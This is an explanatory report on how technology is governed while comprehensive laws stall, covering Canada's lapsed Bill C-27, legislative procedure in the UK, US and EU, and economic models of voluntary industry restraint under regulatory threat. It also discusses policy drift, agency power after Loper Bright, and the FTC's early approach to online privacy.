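# Technology governance while a comprehensive law is pending

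## What legislative limbo is and how governance goes on during it

Legislative limbo is the period in which lawmakers have proposed or officially promised a comprehensive law but have neither passed nor permanently abandoned it. A comprehensive law is one statute meant to set the general rules for a whole field. Canada's attempt to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) went through such a period. In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy statute and a privacy tribunal with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the country's first attempt at broad rules for AI systems. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023, and a committee then considered it at 34 meetings, according to the Parliament of Canada's official record, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. The law firm Gowling WLG noted that the committee was still reviewing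 the text clause by clause when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ended the parliamentary session, and Bill C-27 lapsed.

Waits like this one are common in technology policy. Governments in North America and Europe have proposed comprehensive laws on privacy, online platforms and AI, often years before any such law passed, and many of the proposals never became law. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing products, regulators keep receiving complaints and courts keep hearing cases, so decisions about what companies may do are still made without the legislature.

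### How bills end

In Canada, a bill that has not received Royal Assent by prorogation is "entirely terminated", according to *The Parliamentary Cycle*, a chapter of the House of Commons of Canada's procedure manual. The House can revive the bill at the stage it had reached, by unanimous consent or by adopting a motion after debate. Dissolution, which precedes a general election, ends all business. Bill C-27 went through both prorogation and dissolution. In January 2025 the law firm Fasken rated its chance of revival as remote in *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025). Parliament was due back on 24 March, but the government called a snap election the day before, according to Wagner, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. An earlier privacy reform bill from 2020 had also died when the 2021 election was called, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025), so Canadian privacy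 reform has been pending for longer than any single bill has existed.

Britain follows the same rule with a wider exception. According to the UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session*, a minister can table a motion to carry a government bill into the next session if the bill began in the House of Commons. A bill can be carried over only once, normally has 12 months from its first reading to become law, and cannot be carried past a general election. Each session opens with the King's Speech, in which the government announces its legislative plans for the coming year. A session usually lasts about a year, although the one that opened in July 2024 ran until 29 April 2026, as the MP Valerie Vaz (2026) reported. The speech contains no draft text, so a subject can enter limbo before anyone has published a bill.

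A bill in the United States must pass within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. If it doesn't, it dies unless a member introduces it again, as Senator Bingaman's office explained in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed by the end* (2010). Most bills never get close to a vote. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the committee chair picks the few that will get a hearing or a drafting session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders then decide which bills reach the floor.

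The Senate adds a further barrier. Opponents can hold up an ordinary bill indefinitely by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of 100 votes, rather than a simple majority. Opponents usually get two chances, since they can filibuster the motion to take up the bill and then the bill itself. They seldom need to speak for hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, the threat alone can lead the majority leader to leave a bill off the schedule, or push its sponsors to accept changes they dislike.

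Few bills become law. Members had introduced nearly 19,000 bills by the last weeks of the 2023–24 Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era*. The data service Legis1 counted 274 laws in the end, or roughly one for every 70 bills. The average since 1989 is above 380 laws per Congress, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), which attributed much of the shortfall to split party control of Congress and the White House. Divided government is about to return. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 but are four votes short of 60, and President Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, according to Mesa's (2026) *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Bills still pending when the new Congress convenes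 in January 2027 will have to start over.

In the European Union (EU), a proposal stays open until somebody closes it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on them. Elections interrupt only the Parliament's part. Its unfinished work formally lapses, but its political leaders can decide to resume it and usually do. In *Unfinished business from the ninth term*, Grošek (2024) counted some 174 files open under the ordinary legislative procedure in July 2024. After the previous election, the leaders had resumed work on 37 files that had not yet had a first vote in the full Parliament and on dozens of others, and had asked the Commission to withdraw only 12 proposals.

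The European Commission decides whether to withdraw a pending proposal. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in April 2015 that this power is inseparable from the Commission's right to propose laws (Poptcheva, 2015). The European Commission's *2025 Commission work programme* listed 123 pending proposals and 37 for withdrawal. The final list, in the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), included an ePrivacy Regulation from 2017, an AI Liability Directive from 2022 and a proposal on access to EU documents that had been open since 2008. The Parliament has gone to court over another item, a 2023 proposal on patents essential to technical standards, though Preiss (2025), in *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission's right to withdraw bills*, expected the challenge to face a steep legal test.

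The difference affects how companies can use the wait. A European proposal may change a good deal in negotiation, but companies can follow one text in one file, sometimes for a decade. An American sponsor can rewrite a bill each time it is reintroduced, and the next committee chair may have no interest in it.

### Why comprehensive bills stall

Narrow bills move through the same institutions more easily than comprehensive ones. Most bills that the House of Representatives considers go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. This suits short bills that have little opposition. A comprehensive bill has more provisions to object to and often falls under several committees, each of which may work only on its own portion.

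In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer gives the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 as an example of technology legislation that does pass. The act, which passed unanimously, required the Federal Communications Commission to tighten restrictions on foreign telecom suppliers deemed a security threat. On the blog Technology Liberation Front in 2020, Thierer contrasted this kind of success with comprehensive privacy legislation, which people had predicted session after session but which never passed, and with a national framework for driverless cars, which failed repeatedly although it was much less controversial. These examples are consistent with legislative procedure, but they are not a count of which bills pass. Thierer concedes that technology bills are hard to track statistically because the boundaries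 of the field keep moving, and the blog openly campaigns against internet regulation.

In Canada, prorogation ended three digital bills at once. The law firm Fasken thought the bill on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure was the most likely to return unchanged, because it was furthest along and had cross-party support. Fasken did not expect the same for Bill C-27. There was broad agreement that Canada needed a new privacy law, but the bill combined that reform with an AI act that the government had written with little prior consultation and then tried to redesign while Parliament was considering it. The dispute over the AI act therefore held up privacy reform.

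In the United States, two disputes recur in almost every comprehensive technology bill. The first is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The federal law can displace all of them, or it can set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Companies that sell nationwide generally want full preemption because one rule is cheaper to follow than fifty. Members of Congress from states with stricter laws are reluctant to vote those protections away. The second dispute is over the private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation without waiting for a regulator. Consumer advocates want it because a regulator has limited staff and may lose interest after an election. Businesses fear class actions, in which one technical violation affecting millions of users becomes an enormous claim.

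The obvious compromise is a single national rule in exchange for the right to sue. But a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the compromise has to satisfy most of both parties, and each side can often do better by waiting. A company may prefer no federal law to one that invites lawsuits, and an advocate may prefer strong state laws to a weak national one. Narrow bills mostly avoid this problem because they displace few state laws and create few new grounds for suing.

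Delay can also make the dispute over preemption harder to settle. As states pass their own laws, companies have more reason to want a national rule, and more state delegations have laws that such a rule could override. Thierer noted in 2020 that Congress had still not acted, although people had long expected the growing patchwork of state laws to force it to.

### What fills the wait

While a law is pending, governance continues through five kinds of activity. *Soft guidance* consists of principles, codes and recommendations from a public body that a firm can ignore without penalty. The US Department of Transportation, for example, had issued four versions of its guidance on driverless cars by early 2020, when there was still no federal statute on the subject. A *stopgap code* is soft guidance that a government issues expressly to cover the time until a pending law applies, as Canada did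 for generative AI in 2023.

*Anticipatory compliance* means meeting a law's expected requirements before it becomes binding. For example, many companies rewrote their privacy notices in the months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018. *Forestalling self-regulation* is voluntary restraint that firms adopt to make a law less likely or weaker. American online advertising networks agreed on a privacy code in 2000, while the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, was urging Congress to legislate. The two can look alike, since in both cases companies change their behaviour before any law requires it. The content of the changes often indicates the motive, because firms preparing for a law tend to follow the draft text, while those hoping to prevent one tend to offer something milder.

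*Policy drift* occurs when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules, so the existing rules have different effects. When the European Commission dropped the ePrivacy Regulation, a directive from 2002 remained in force, as heise online reported in *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*. The law firm Reed Smith complained that authorities were stretching the wording of the directive's outdated cookie rule to cover newer techniques. Old rules are the norm. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated.

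In *existing-law enforcement*, regulators, prosecutors or private plaintiffs apply older, general statutes to a new technology. For example, Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission can use that ban against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Such cases often end in a *consent order*, a settlement in which the firm accepts binding duties towards the regulator, usually without admitting fault.

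Observers disagree about whether soft law or existing hard law does more to govern technology while a comprehensive law is pending. Thierer holds that "soft law", which for Thierer includes industry standards, private certification and supervised trials as well as official guidance, has become the dominant way of governing new technology. Yet Thierer also accepts that soft law is backed by the threat of hard law, including product recalls, deception claims and liability suits. If a carmaker follows voluntary guidance because a jury might later hold a departure from it against the company, the courts are partly responsible for its compliance. A long list of guidance documents shows only what officials published, so it cannot settle which kind of law has more effect.

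### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply whenever a comprehensive law is pending, from American online privacy in 1998 to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that build them) in December 2026.

1. Who set the rule that firms followed? It may have been a ministry, a trade association, a state legislature, a foreign parliament or a court. Sometimes no one set a new rule.
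2. Could anyone enforce it? This means a fine, a lawsuit or an order, and it matters whether anyone ever used the power.
3. Did conduct change? Signing a code is not a change in conduct. Altered products, tests actually run and data no longer collected are.
4. Did the change last once the bill faded? Restraint that ends when the threat ends was a response to the threat.

The answers show which force dominated. It was soft guidance if firms followed a public body's advice that nobody could punish them for ignoring, and anticipatory compliance if they worked to the text of a coming law. It was policy drift if old rules stayed the same while the technology outgrew them. If the operative duty came from a state, a foreign legislature or an older statute, binding rules from another source filled the gap. A forestalling code is closest to soft guidance, although it comes from industry, and it can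 gain some force when a regulator treats a broken public promise as deception. Many cases are mixed, and in those the second and third answers matter most, because a rule governs only if it changes something.

The method is limited because only a handful of cases are well documented, and nobody can observe the same industry in the same years without the pending bill. A company that tightened its data practices during a privacy debate may have been reacting to a breach, a large customer or a European rule. Looking at timing helps a little, as does comparing firms that a bill would have covered with firms it would not, but neither cleanly separates the causes.

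Stalled bills are also far from a random sample. Laws that pass within a year leave no waiting period to study, and the bills that do wait are mostly those that well-organised industries oppose. These industries are also best able to write their own codes, so self-regulation is probably more common in these cases than across technology as a whole. It is hardest to tell whether a change lasted in the United States, where sponsors can reintroduce a dead bill every two years and few bills are abandoned on a definite date.

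## Why a law that may never pass still changes behaviour

Economists have studied voluntary restraint under the threat of a law mostly in the case of pollution, where factory emissions can be measured and governments often threaten rules long before they write them. Their models also apply to technology because they assume only that a law would impose costs on a firm and that it may or may not pass.

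### What a threat is worth to a firm

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a choice. The polluter can agree to cut its emissions now, or refuse and take the chance that the legislature will impose a cut. Call the cost of the voluntary measures V, the cost of complying with the law C, and the chance that the law passes if there is no agreement p. A firm that cares only about its expected costs accepts the agreement when

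V ≤ p × C.

The regulator may also prefer an agreement because a modest cut that is certain can be worth more than a larger one that may never come, and because agreements can cost less to administer. Segerson and Miceli found that, with a single firm, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off. The agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass. If that probability, p, is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that would be best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

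Suppose a bill would cost a company $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The company should be willing to spend up to $4 million on voluntary measures that would forestall it. If an election then brings in new committee chairs and the chance falls to 5 percent, the company should spend at most $500,000. Voluntary commitments, or at least the parts with yearly costs, should therefore shrink when a bill becomes less likely to pass.

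The $4 million is the most a company should spend on restraint. It will try to spend only what it takes to stop the bill, and restraint that only makes passage less likely is worth less. For example, measures that cut the chance of passage from 40 to 20 percent save an expected $2 million, so the company should spend no more than that on them.

In Illustration 2, the company takes the bill's chances of passing as given and decides only when to prepare for it. Complying now costs $3 million. Waiting costs nothing if the bill dies but $8 million if it passes, because the company must then rebuild its systems in a hurry. If p is the probability that the bill passes, the expected cost of waiting is $8 million × p, so complying now is cheaper only when p exceeds 3/8, or 37.5 percent. The company should therefore start work if the bill has a 50 percent chance of passing, but wait if the chance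 is 30 percent.

A stable draft and demanding customers can matter as much as the law's chance of passing. If the final text is likely to differ from the draft, and the company would have to spend another $2 million correcting its early work, the expected cost of early compliance is $(3 + 2p) million, and it pays only when p is above 0.5. If instead the early work needs no correction and wins the company $2 million of business from cautious customers, its net cost is $1 million and the threshold drops to 0.125.

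The two motives also lead companies to behave differently after a bill fails. A company that prepared for the law has already spent the money and has little reason to remove a working system unless that system is expensive to run. A company that was trying to stop the bill, however, has got what it wanted and sees further spending on restraint as wasted.

### Keeping opponents out of the legislature

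Bills need someone to campaign for them, and campaigning is expensive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) builds a model around that expense. First, the firms in an industry choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise, which costs them a fixed amount. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

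Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting just enough that consumers would gain nothing by fighting for more. Since a fight takes time and money, consumers will settle for somewhat less than the law would have given them, and the firms save the difference. Economists call this "preempting" regulation, but "forestalling" avoids confusion with federal preemption of state law.

How much voluntary restraint firms offer depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If organising is very hard, consumers stay out of politics whatever the firms do, so the firms do nothing. As organising gets easier, firms have to offer more. In some versions of the model, when organising becomes very easy, the restraint needed to keep consumers out of politics costs firms more than the law would, so they stop restraining themselves and fight the bill instead. Maxwell and colleagues therefore concluded that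 public money for consumer advocates can backfire by destroying a voluntary arrangement that both sides preferred.

They also showed that, under certain conditions, firms and consumers both end up better off than they would after a lobbying contest. This is a modest standard, because in the same model the contest produces less pollution control than would be best for society. Consumers are numerous, and each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

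The result assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because the firm has built it into its production process. This assumption fits technology badly. Maxwell and colleagues noted that a measure the firm can undo has no strategic effect, since it gives consumers no reason to refrain from pressing for a law. A chemical plant that has installed new equipment has made a binding commitment, but a company that publishes principles on its website can easily rewrite them.

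In the model, the outcome of the political contest is also known in advance. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) allows for a bill that fails even after campaigners organise and the regulator proposes it. In this second model, cutting pollution by an amount z costs the industry z². A bill passes with probability p and, if it does, requires a cut of 0.5. Campaigners must pay k to enter politics, and they stay out if the industry has already cut by 0.5 − k/p. The industry then compares the cost of making that cut with the expected cost of doing nothing, which is p × 0.25. The results for k = 0.05 are as follows.

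| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary cut that keeps campaigners out | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | none needed | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | makes a small cut |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | nothing, and takes its chances |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | makes a large cut |

When the law is unlikely to pass, a small concession is enough to stop campaigners from pushing for the law, so the industry makes one. When the law is nearly certain, the industry saves money by giving campaigners slightly less than the law would. In between, satisfying campaigners is expensive and the law may well fail, so the industry concedes nothing and risks the law passing. Illustration 1 is therefore too simple, because if a bill's chances drop from 0.9 to 0.5, all the voluntary action it prompted may stop,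 while a further drop to 0.15 could bring some of it back in a cheaper form.

Firms usually don't know how hard it is for their opponents to organise. Lyon and Maxwell found that this uncertainty can lead firms to do more voluntarily, since an industry may decide to satisfy even the best-organised group it might face. This strategy is most attractive when the possible groups differ little and a bill would probably pass. They offered it as one reason American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in the early 2000s, when the Bush administration opposed mandatory limits. Through the Chicago Climate Exchange, 28 large companies had promised to reduce their emissions by 4 percent by 2006.

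### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea on American factories in the 1998 working-paper version of their study. A 1986 federal law required factories to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues tracked 17 of these chemicals, which they described as unregulated, in each state from 1987 to 1992. They divided the quantity released by the value of shipments from the seven industries responsible for most of it, and tested whether this rate was lower where the threat of regulation was greater.

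They measured the threat by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. Because pollution may itself affect who lives in a state and who joins such groups, they first predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, including education and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, and used the predicted figure in the main test.

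One additional environmental group member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5 percent below the average, a statistically significant result. States with more members also made larger reductions over the period. The effect is small compared with the national trend. Other things equal, the release rate fell by nearly twice that amount each year, and total releases of the 17 chemicals dropped by 40 percent in five years. The method is also only as reliable as the characteristics it uses for prediction. If states with more graduates have newer factories, the effect of newer equipment would wrongly be attributed to environmental groups.

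Maxwell and colleagues saw the national decline as further support, because published data made it cheaper for campaigners to organise. Other explanations fit equally well. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that reporting firms lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first data came out, and that the firms with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than their competitors. Managers may have been worrying about investors rather than legislators.

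The 33/50 Program, a voluntary scheme that the EPA launched in February 1991, also covered the 17 chemicals. It aimed to cut their releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined got publicity and technical help, and faced no penalty if they failed or dropped out. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, against 22 percent for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggested that the programme may have signalled a greater threat of federal regulation.

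It is doubtful that the programme itself had any effect. Vidovic and Khanna (2007, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*) studied the companies that joined and found that the programme's apparent effect vanished once they accounted for changes over time, according to Innes and Sam (2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*). Vidovic and Khanna (2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*) then examined 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined. Only 126 of the factories had made a commitment of their own. Those 126 cut their releases by 46.3 percent between 1991 and 1995, and the other 1,908 by 42.8 percent. After adjusting for each factory's past emissions and local circumstances, Vidovic and Khanna found no significant effect of taking part.

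The dispute isn't settled. In the EPA's complete records for participating companies, the gap was wider, with cuts of 52.3 percent at committed factories and 39.5 percent at the rest. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used records of which factories had signed up, but they included companies outside the programme and found that participation was associated with lower releases. Innes and Sam found evidence that a wish to forestall regulation was one of several motives behind the voluntary cuts.

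These results are stronger evidence against sign-up schemes than against the threat models. A threatened law would apply to every factory that emits the chemical, whether or not it joined a scheme. If the threat caused the decline, members and non-members should have cut emissions by similar amounts, which is what Vidovic and Khanna found. But cheaper clean technology or rules on overlapping pollutants would produce the same pattern. A list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of an effect, and so is a fall in harm measured only among signatories.

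### Free riders and empty promises

When several firms face the same bill, each would prefer that the others make the concessions needed to stop it. Suppose a bill has a 40 percent chance of passing and would cost each of five companies $10 million, while a voluntary code would cost each of them $3 million. If the bill's supporters will back down only when all five sign the code, every company signs, because a company that refused would face an expected loss of $4 million. If four signatures are enough, one company can stay out and pay nothing, so each would prefer to let the other four sign.

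Segerson and Miceli concluded that free riding can prevent an agreement altogether. Dawson and Segerson (2000), however, found in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that when an industry must meet a collective target or face an emissions tax, a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part even if the others free ride. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms that can't coordinate still restrain themselves, but they commit to less and can forestall a law only when it is fairly costly for consumers to organise. Maxwell and colleagues therefore argued that competition authorities should let industries agree on common pollution limits.

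Having more firms in an industry could make restraint either more or less common, because it worsens free-riding but also changes how hard each side lobbies. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study of the 33/50 Program that found companies in less concentrated industries were more likely to join.

A firm that signs a voluntary commitment may still do nothing. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act improved after promising to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were the least reliable.

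The finding about sanctions does not contradict the threat models, because Segerson and Miceli explain why a firm agrees to restraint, while Short and Toffel measured what happened afterwards. A threat may lead firms to make promises they have no wish to keep. Routine inspections under a law already in force led firms to keep their promises, and a pending bill provides no inspectors. This suggests that voluntary codes will change conduct mainly in fields where a regulator with existing powers is already monitoring firms.

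### Who gains when nothing passes

All these models start from the absence of a law, but some groups want no law to pass. The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea of policy drift in the early 2000s to explain how American social programmes shrank while Congress left their rules unchanged. The standard example is the federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009 and had lost more than a quarter of its value to inflation by 2022.

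Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, pointed out that voters seldom notice a bill that never reached the floor, so opponents who could never win a vote to repeal a popular protection can let it wear away. This can also happen without deliberate obstruction, because Congress may have other priorities.

Galvin and Hacker were mainly interested in how the losers respond. While the old rules stay in place, the losers can't fix the problem directly, so they turn elsewhere, usually to the states, the courts or administrative agencies. Established groups look for new money and allies, and new groups form to represent people the old rules no longer protect, though the two often quarrel. Their gains tend to be patchy because states differ widely in their willingness to act and an executive order applies only to the executive branch.

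If this activity creates enough conflict and uncertainty, some of the winners may eventually decide that a new law is safer than more drift, and change sides. Galvin and Hacker traced this pattern in four fields from the mid-twentieth century onwards. It ended in major legislation in health care and welfare, but had not in labour law or disability insurance. They chose only fields with severe drift, and all four took decades. Technology changes the facts faster than inflation or demography does, so the same sequence might run more quickly in technology governance, but their cases can't show that.

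Rules that drift out of date are also hard to challenge in court. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) distinguishes two ways a rule can freeze. A frozen number, such as the minimum wage, becomes outdated as prices or populations change. A frozen category keeps its wording while the activity it describes changes. American unemployment insurance, for example, covers employees, so it has protected a smaller share of workers as companies have come to rely on independent contractors.

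Drift gives these rules several kinds of legal protection. The harm builds up slowly, and the people who suffer it may not know which rule is responsible, so it is difficult to show a court a specific injury. Judges are reluctant to update statutes on Congress's behalf, and they like clear rules even when they are outdated. Lawmakers can say that they never intended the result. The protection isn't complete. In 1992 the Supreme Court confirmed that states could require a company to collect sales tax only if it was physically present in the state. Online shopping then made the rule very costly to the states, and the Court abandoned it in 2018. The states replaced it with fixed thresholds, typically $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions, which also began to drift as online trade grew and small sellers crossed them.

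### Why industry sometimes asks for a federal law

Galvin and Hacker describe in general terms winners who change sides. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian explain why an entire industry might do so. They argue that Congress began to regulate air pollution in the 1960s, before environmentalists had an effective national lobby, because industry wanted it to. Car manufacturers had resisted federal emission standards until California adopted its own and other states began to consider doing the same. Manufacturers might then have had to build different cars for different states, with each legislature free to set stricter standards than the last. Federal standards followed in 1965, and in 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian give a similar account of coal producers,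 who faced state and local limits on sulphur.

Industry also prefers to deal with Congress because it has more influence there. A national trade association can concentrate its lobbyists on one legislature, while local activists who can win in a sympathetic state have trouble persuading Congress. So an industry that opposed all regulation may start to support a federal law once states act, provided that law is weaker than the strictest state law and overrides it.

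Elliott, Ackerman and Millian did not think this explained everything. They attributed the much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970 to competition between politicians, chiefly President Nixon and Senator Muskie, who each wanted credit from voters worried about pollution. An industry can help put a federal bill on the agenda, but it can't control what the bill will say by the time it passes. Asking for preemption is therefore risky, which helps explain why business support for federal bills often depends on a single clause.

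### Agencies, threats and old statutes

Regulators don't have to wait for Congress either. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that an agency can often govern a new industry better by warning firms than by writing rules. It can do this through a speech, a letter, a statement of best practice or a private meeting. Legal scholars had generally disapproved of such methods because they bypass public comment and court review. Wu accepted that formal procedures are better when the facts are clear. But when a technology or business model is new and the facts are still changing, a formal rule may keep the wrong answer in force for years, and a threat is easier to withdraw.

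Firms have to believe the threat, though. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, published four principles for an open internet without adopting them as rules. In 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with customers' file-sharing traffic. Comcast changed its practices but went to court, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC had not shown that it had legal authority for the order. After that ruling the principles had much less force.

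Agencies that want to do more than warn have to find authority in statutes that Congress wrote for other problems. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), by Jody Freeman and David Spence, describes how they do this, mainly through two examples. The EPA used the Clean Air Act of 1970 against greenhouse gases, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission applied a 1930s law to modern electricity markets. Freeman and Spence argued that a polarised Congress had largely stopped updating such laws. They found the agencies fairly cautious, because courts, the White House and congressional committees could all punish them for going too far. They also thought agencies were better placed than judges to adapt old laws.

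That argument relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's expertise, and they must respect a clear grant of discretion from Congress, but ambiguity alone is no longer a reason to defer to the agency. The Court left in place earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*.

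Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, illustrates the change. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes "telecommunications services", which the FCC can regulate much as it regulates telephone companies, from "information services", which it mostly can't. Broadband as people now use it barely existed in 1996, and Congress has never clearly assigned it to either category. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, moved broadband to the stricter category in 2015, moved it back in 2017 and returned it to the stricter category in April 2024. Courts upheld the first three decisions, deferring to the agency under *Chevron* each time.

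The fourth failed on 2 January 2025, when the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, relying on *Loper Bright*, read the 1996 definitions for itself and concluded that broadband is an information service. The FCC therefore had no power to impose its net neutrality rules. By confirming this frozen category, the decision also makes it hard for a future commission to change course again, since the classification now depends on what the statute means rather than on agency policy.

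When a federal agency loses power, states can have more room to regulate, and some net neutrality rules survived this way. California passed its own law in 2018. In 2022 another federal appeals court refused to block it, reasoning that the FCC could not stop states from regulating broadband after giving up its own authority to do so.

*Loper Bright* affects rulemaking under existing law much more than it affects deception cases. An agency that writes a general rule for a new technology under an old statute now runs a greater risk of losing in court. A prosecutor who accuses a company of lying to its customers never relied on *Chevron* deference, because the case depends on what the company said and did. Agencies also lose deference when they deregulate, so a court may reject an agency's narrow reading of a statute.

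### What to expect when a bill stalls

These theories lead to different expectations, and the history of stalled technology bills can contradict each of them.

1. Firms that want to stop a bill should make promises while it is advancing and let them lapse when it fades. If costly promises regularly outlive the bill, something else must be holding the firms to them, such as customers or a regulator.
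2. Preparation should start in earnest only when passage looks likely. It should mostly survive a delay, since the money is already spent. If companies put off work on a law that is certain to apply, or abandon finished systems as soon as it is postponed, the cost comparison in Illustration 2 is a poor guide.
3. Voluntary codes should miss some of the firms that matter, and they should change conduct mainly where somebody with legal powers is checking. An unmonitored code that every major firm joins and obeys at real expense would be evidence against both the free-riding models and Short and Toffel.
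4. Where old rules suit the industry, it should defend them quietly while its critics turn to states, courts and agencies. Drift is a weak explanation if critics stay with the federal bill year after year and nothing happens elsewhere.
5. Business support for a federal law should grow after states have acted, and it should depend on preemption. Strong industry support before any state has passed a law, or for a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing, would not fit the account given by Elliott, Ackerman and Millian.
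6. Agencies should do best with threats and cases that rest on clear statutory powers, and since June 2024 they should be losing more often when they write general rules on the basis of old, ambiguous wording.

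## Online privacy in the United States, 1998–2017

In the late 1990s the United States had privacy statutes for particular kinds of records, such as credit reports, video rentals and cable subscriptions, but no general law on what websites could collect about their visitors. Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) reported that there was still no federal law that directly covered the customer data of a retailer such as Amazon, or that focused on many of the ways Facebook and Google gathered data. For most of this period the main national regulator was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which relied on its long-standing power to stop unfair and deceptive practices.

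### The FTC asks for a law and changes its mind

The FTC began studying online privacy in 1995. It judged websites by four principles that governments had developed since 1973. Notice means telling visitors what a site collects and what it does with the data. Choice lets them refuse uses beyond the original transaction, such as marketing. Access lets them see and correct their data, and security means protecting the data from unauthorised use.

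In 1998 FTC staff examined more than 1,400 websites. Of the 674 that represented US commercial sites as a whole, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent gave any notice of their practices (FTC 1998). The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act the same year. For other users, the FTC preferred to give the industry time to regulate itself. It repeated this advice in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), after a survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found much improvement. A third survey followed in early 2000, and the FTC published the results in *Privacy Online* (2000).

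| Share of websites that | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| posted any statement about privacy (main sample) | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| posted any statement about privacy (busiest sites) | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| posted a full privacy policy (main sample) | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| addressed all four principles (main sample) | no figure | 10% | 20% |

The top row overstates the improvement, because the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites while the later samples came only from busy ones. Comparing only the busiest sites is fairer. The FTC also counted any statement, even a line telling customers that an order form was secure.

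In 2000, staff credited a site with notice if its policy mentioned, however briefly, what data it collected, how it used them and whether it shared them. Even by this generous test, only 20 percent of the main sample and 42 percent of the busiest sites addressed all four principles. Private certification programmes, the industry's main means of enforcement, covered 8 percent of the main sample. The survey did not test whether sites followed their policies.

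In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would require consumer websites to follow the four principles and let an agency write detailed rules. The FTC said it could act against a site that broke its own privacy policy but generally couldn't require a site to have one. A company that promised nothing therefore ran less legal risk than one that made promises. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, calling the proposal an unwarranted reversal of the FTC's support for self-regulation (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, 2000). A lawyer for e-commerce companies told Nextgov that the FTC wanted very broad legislation without looking at what was happening in the market (*FTC, senator seek online privacy rules*, 2000).

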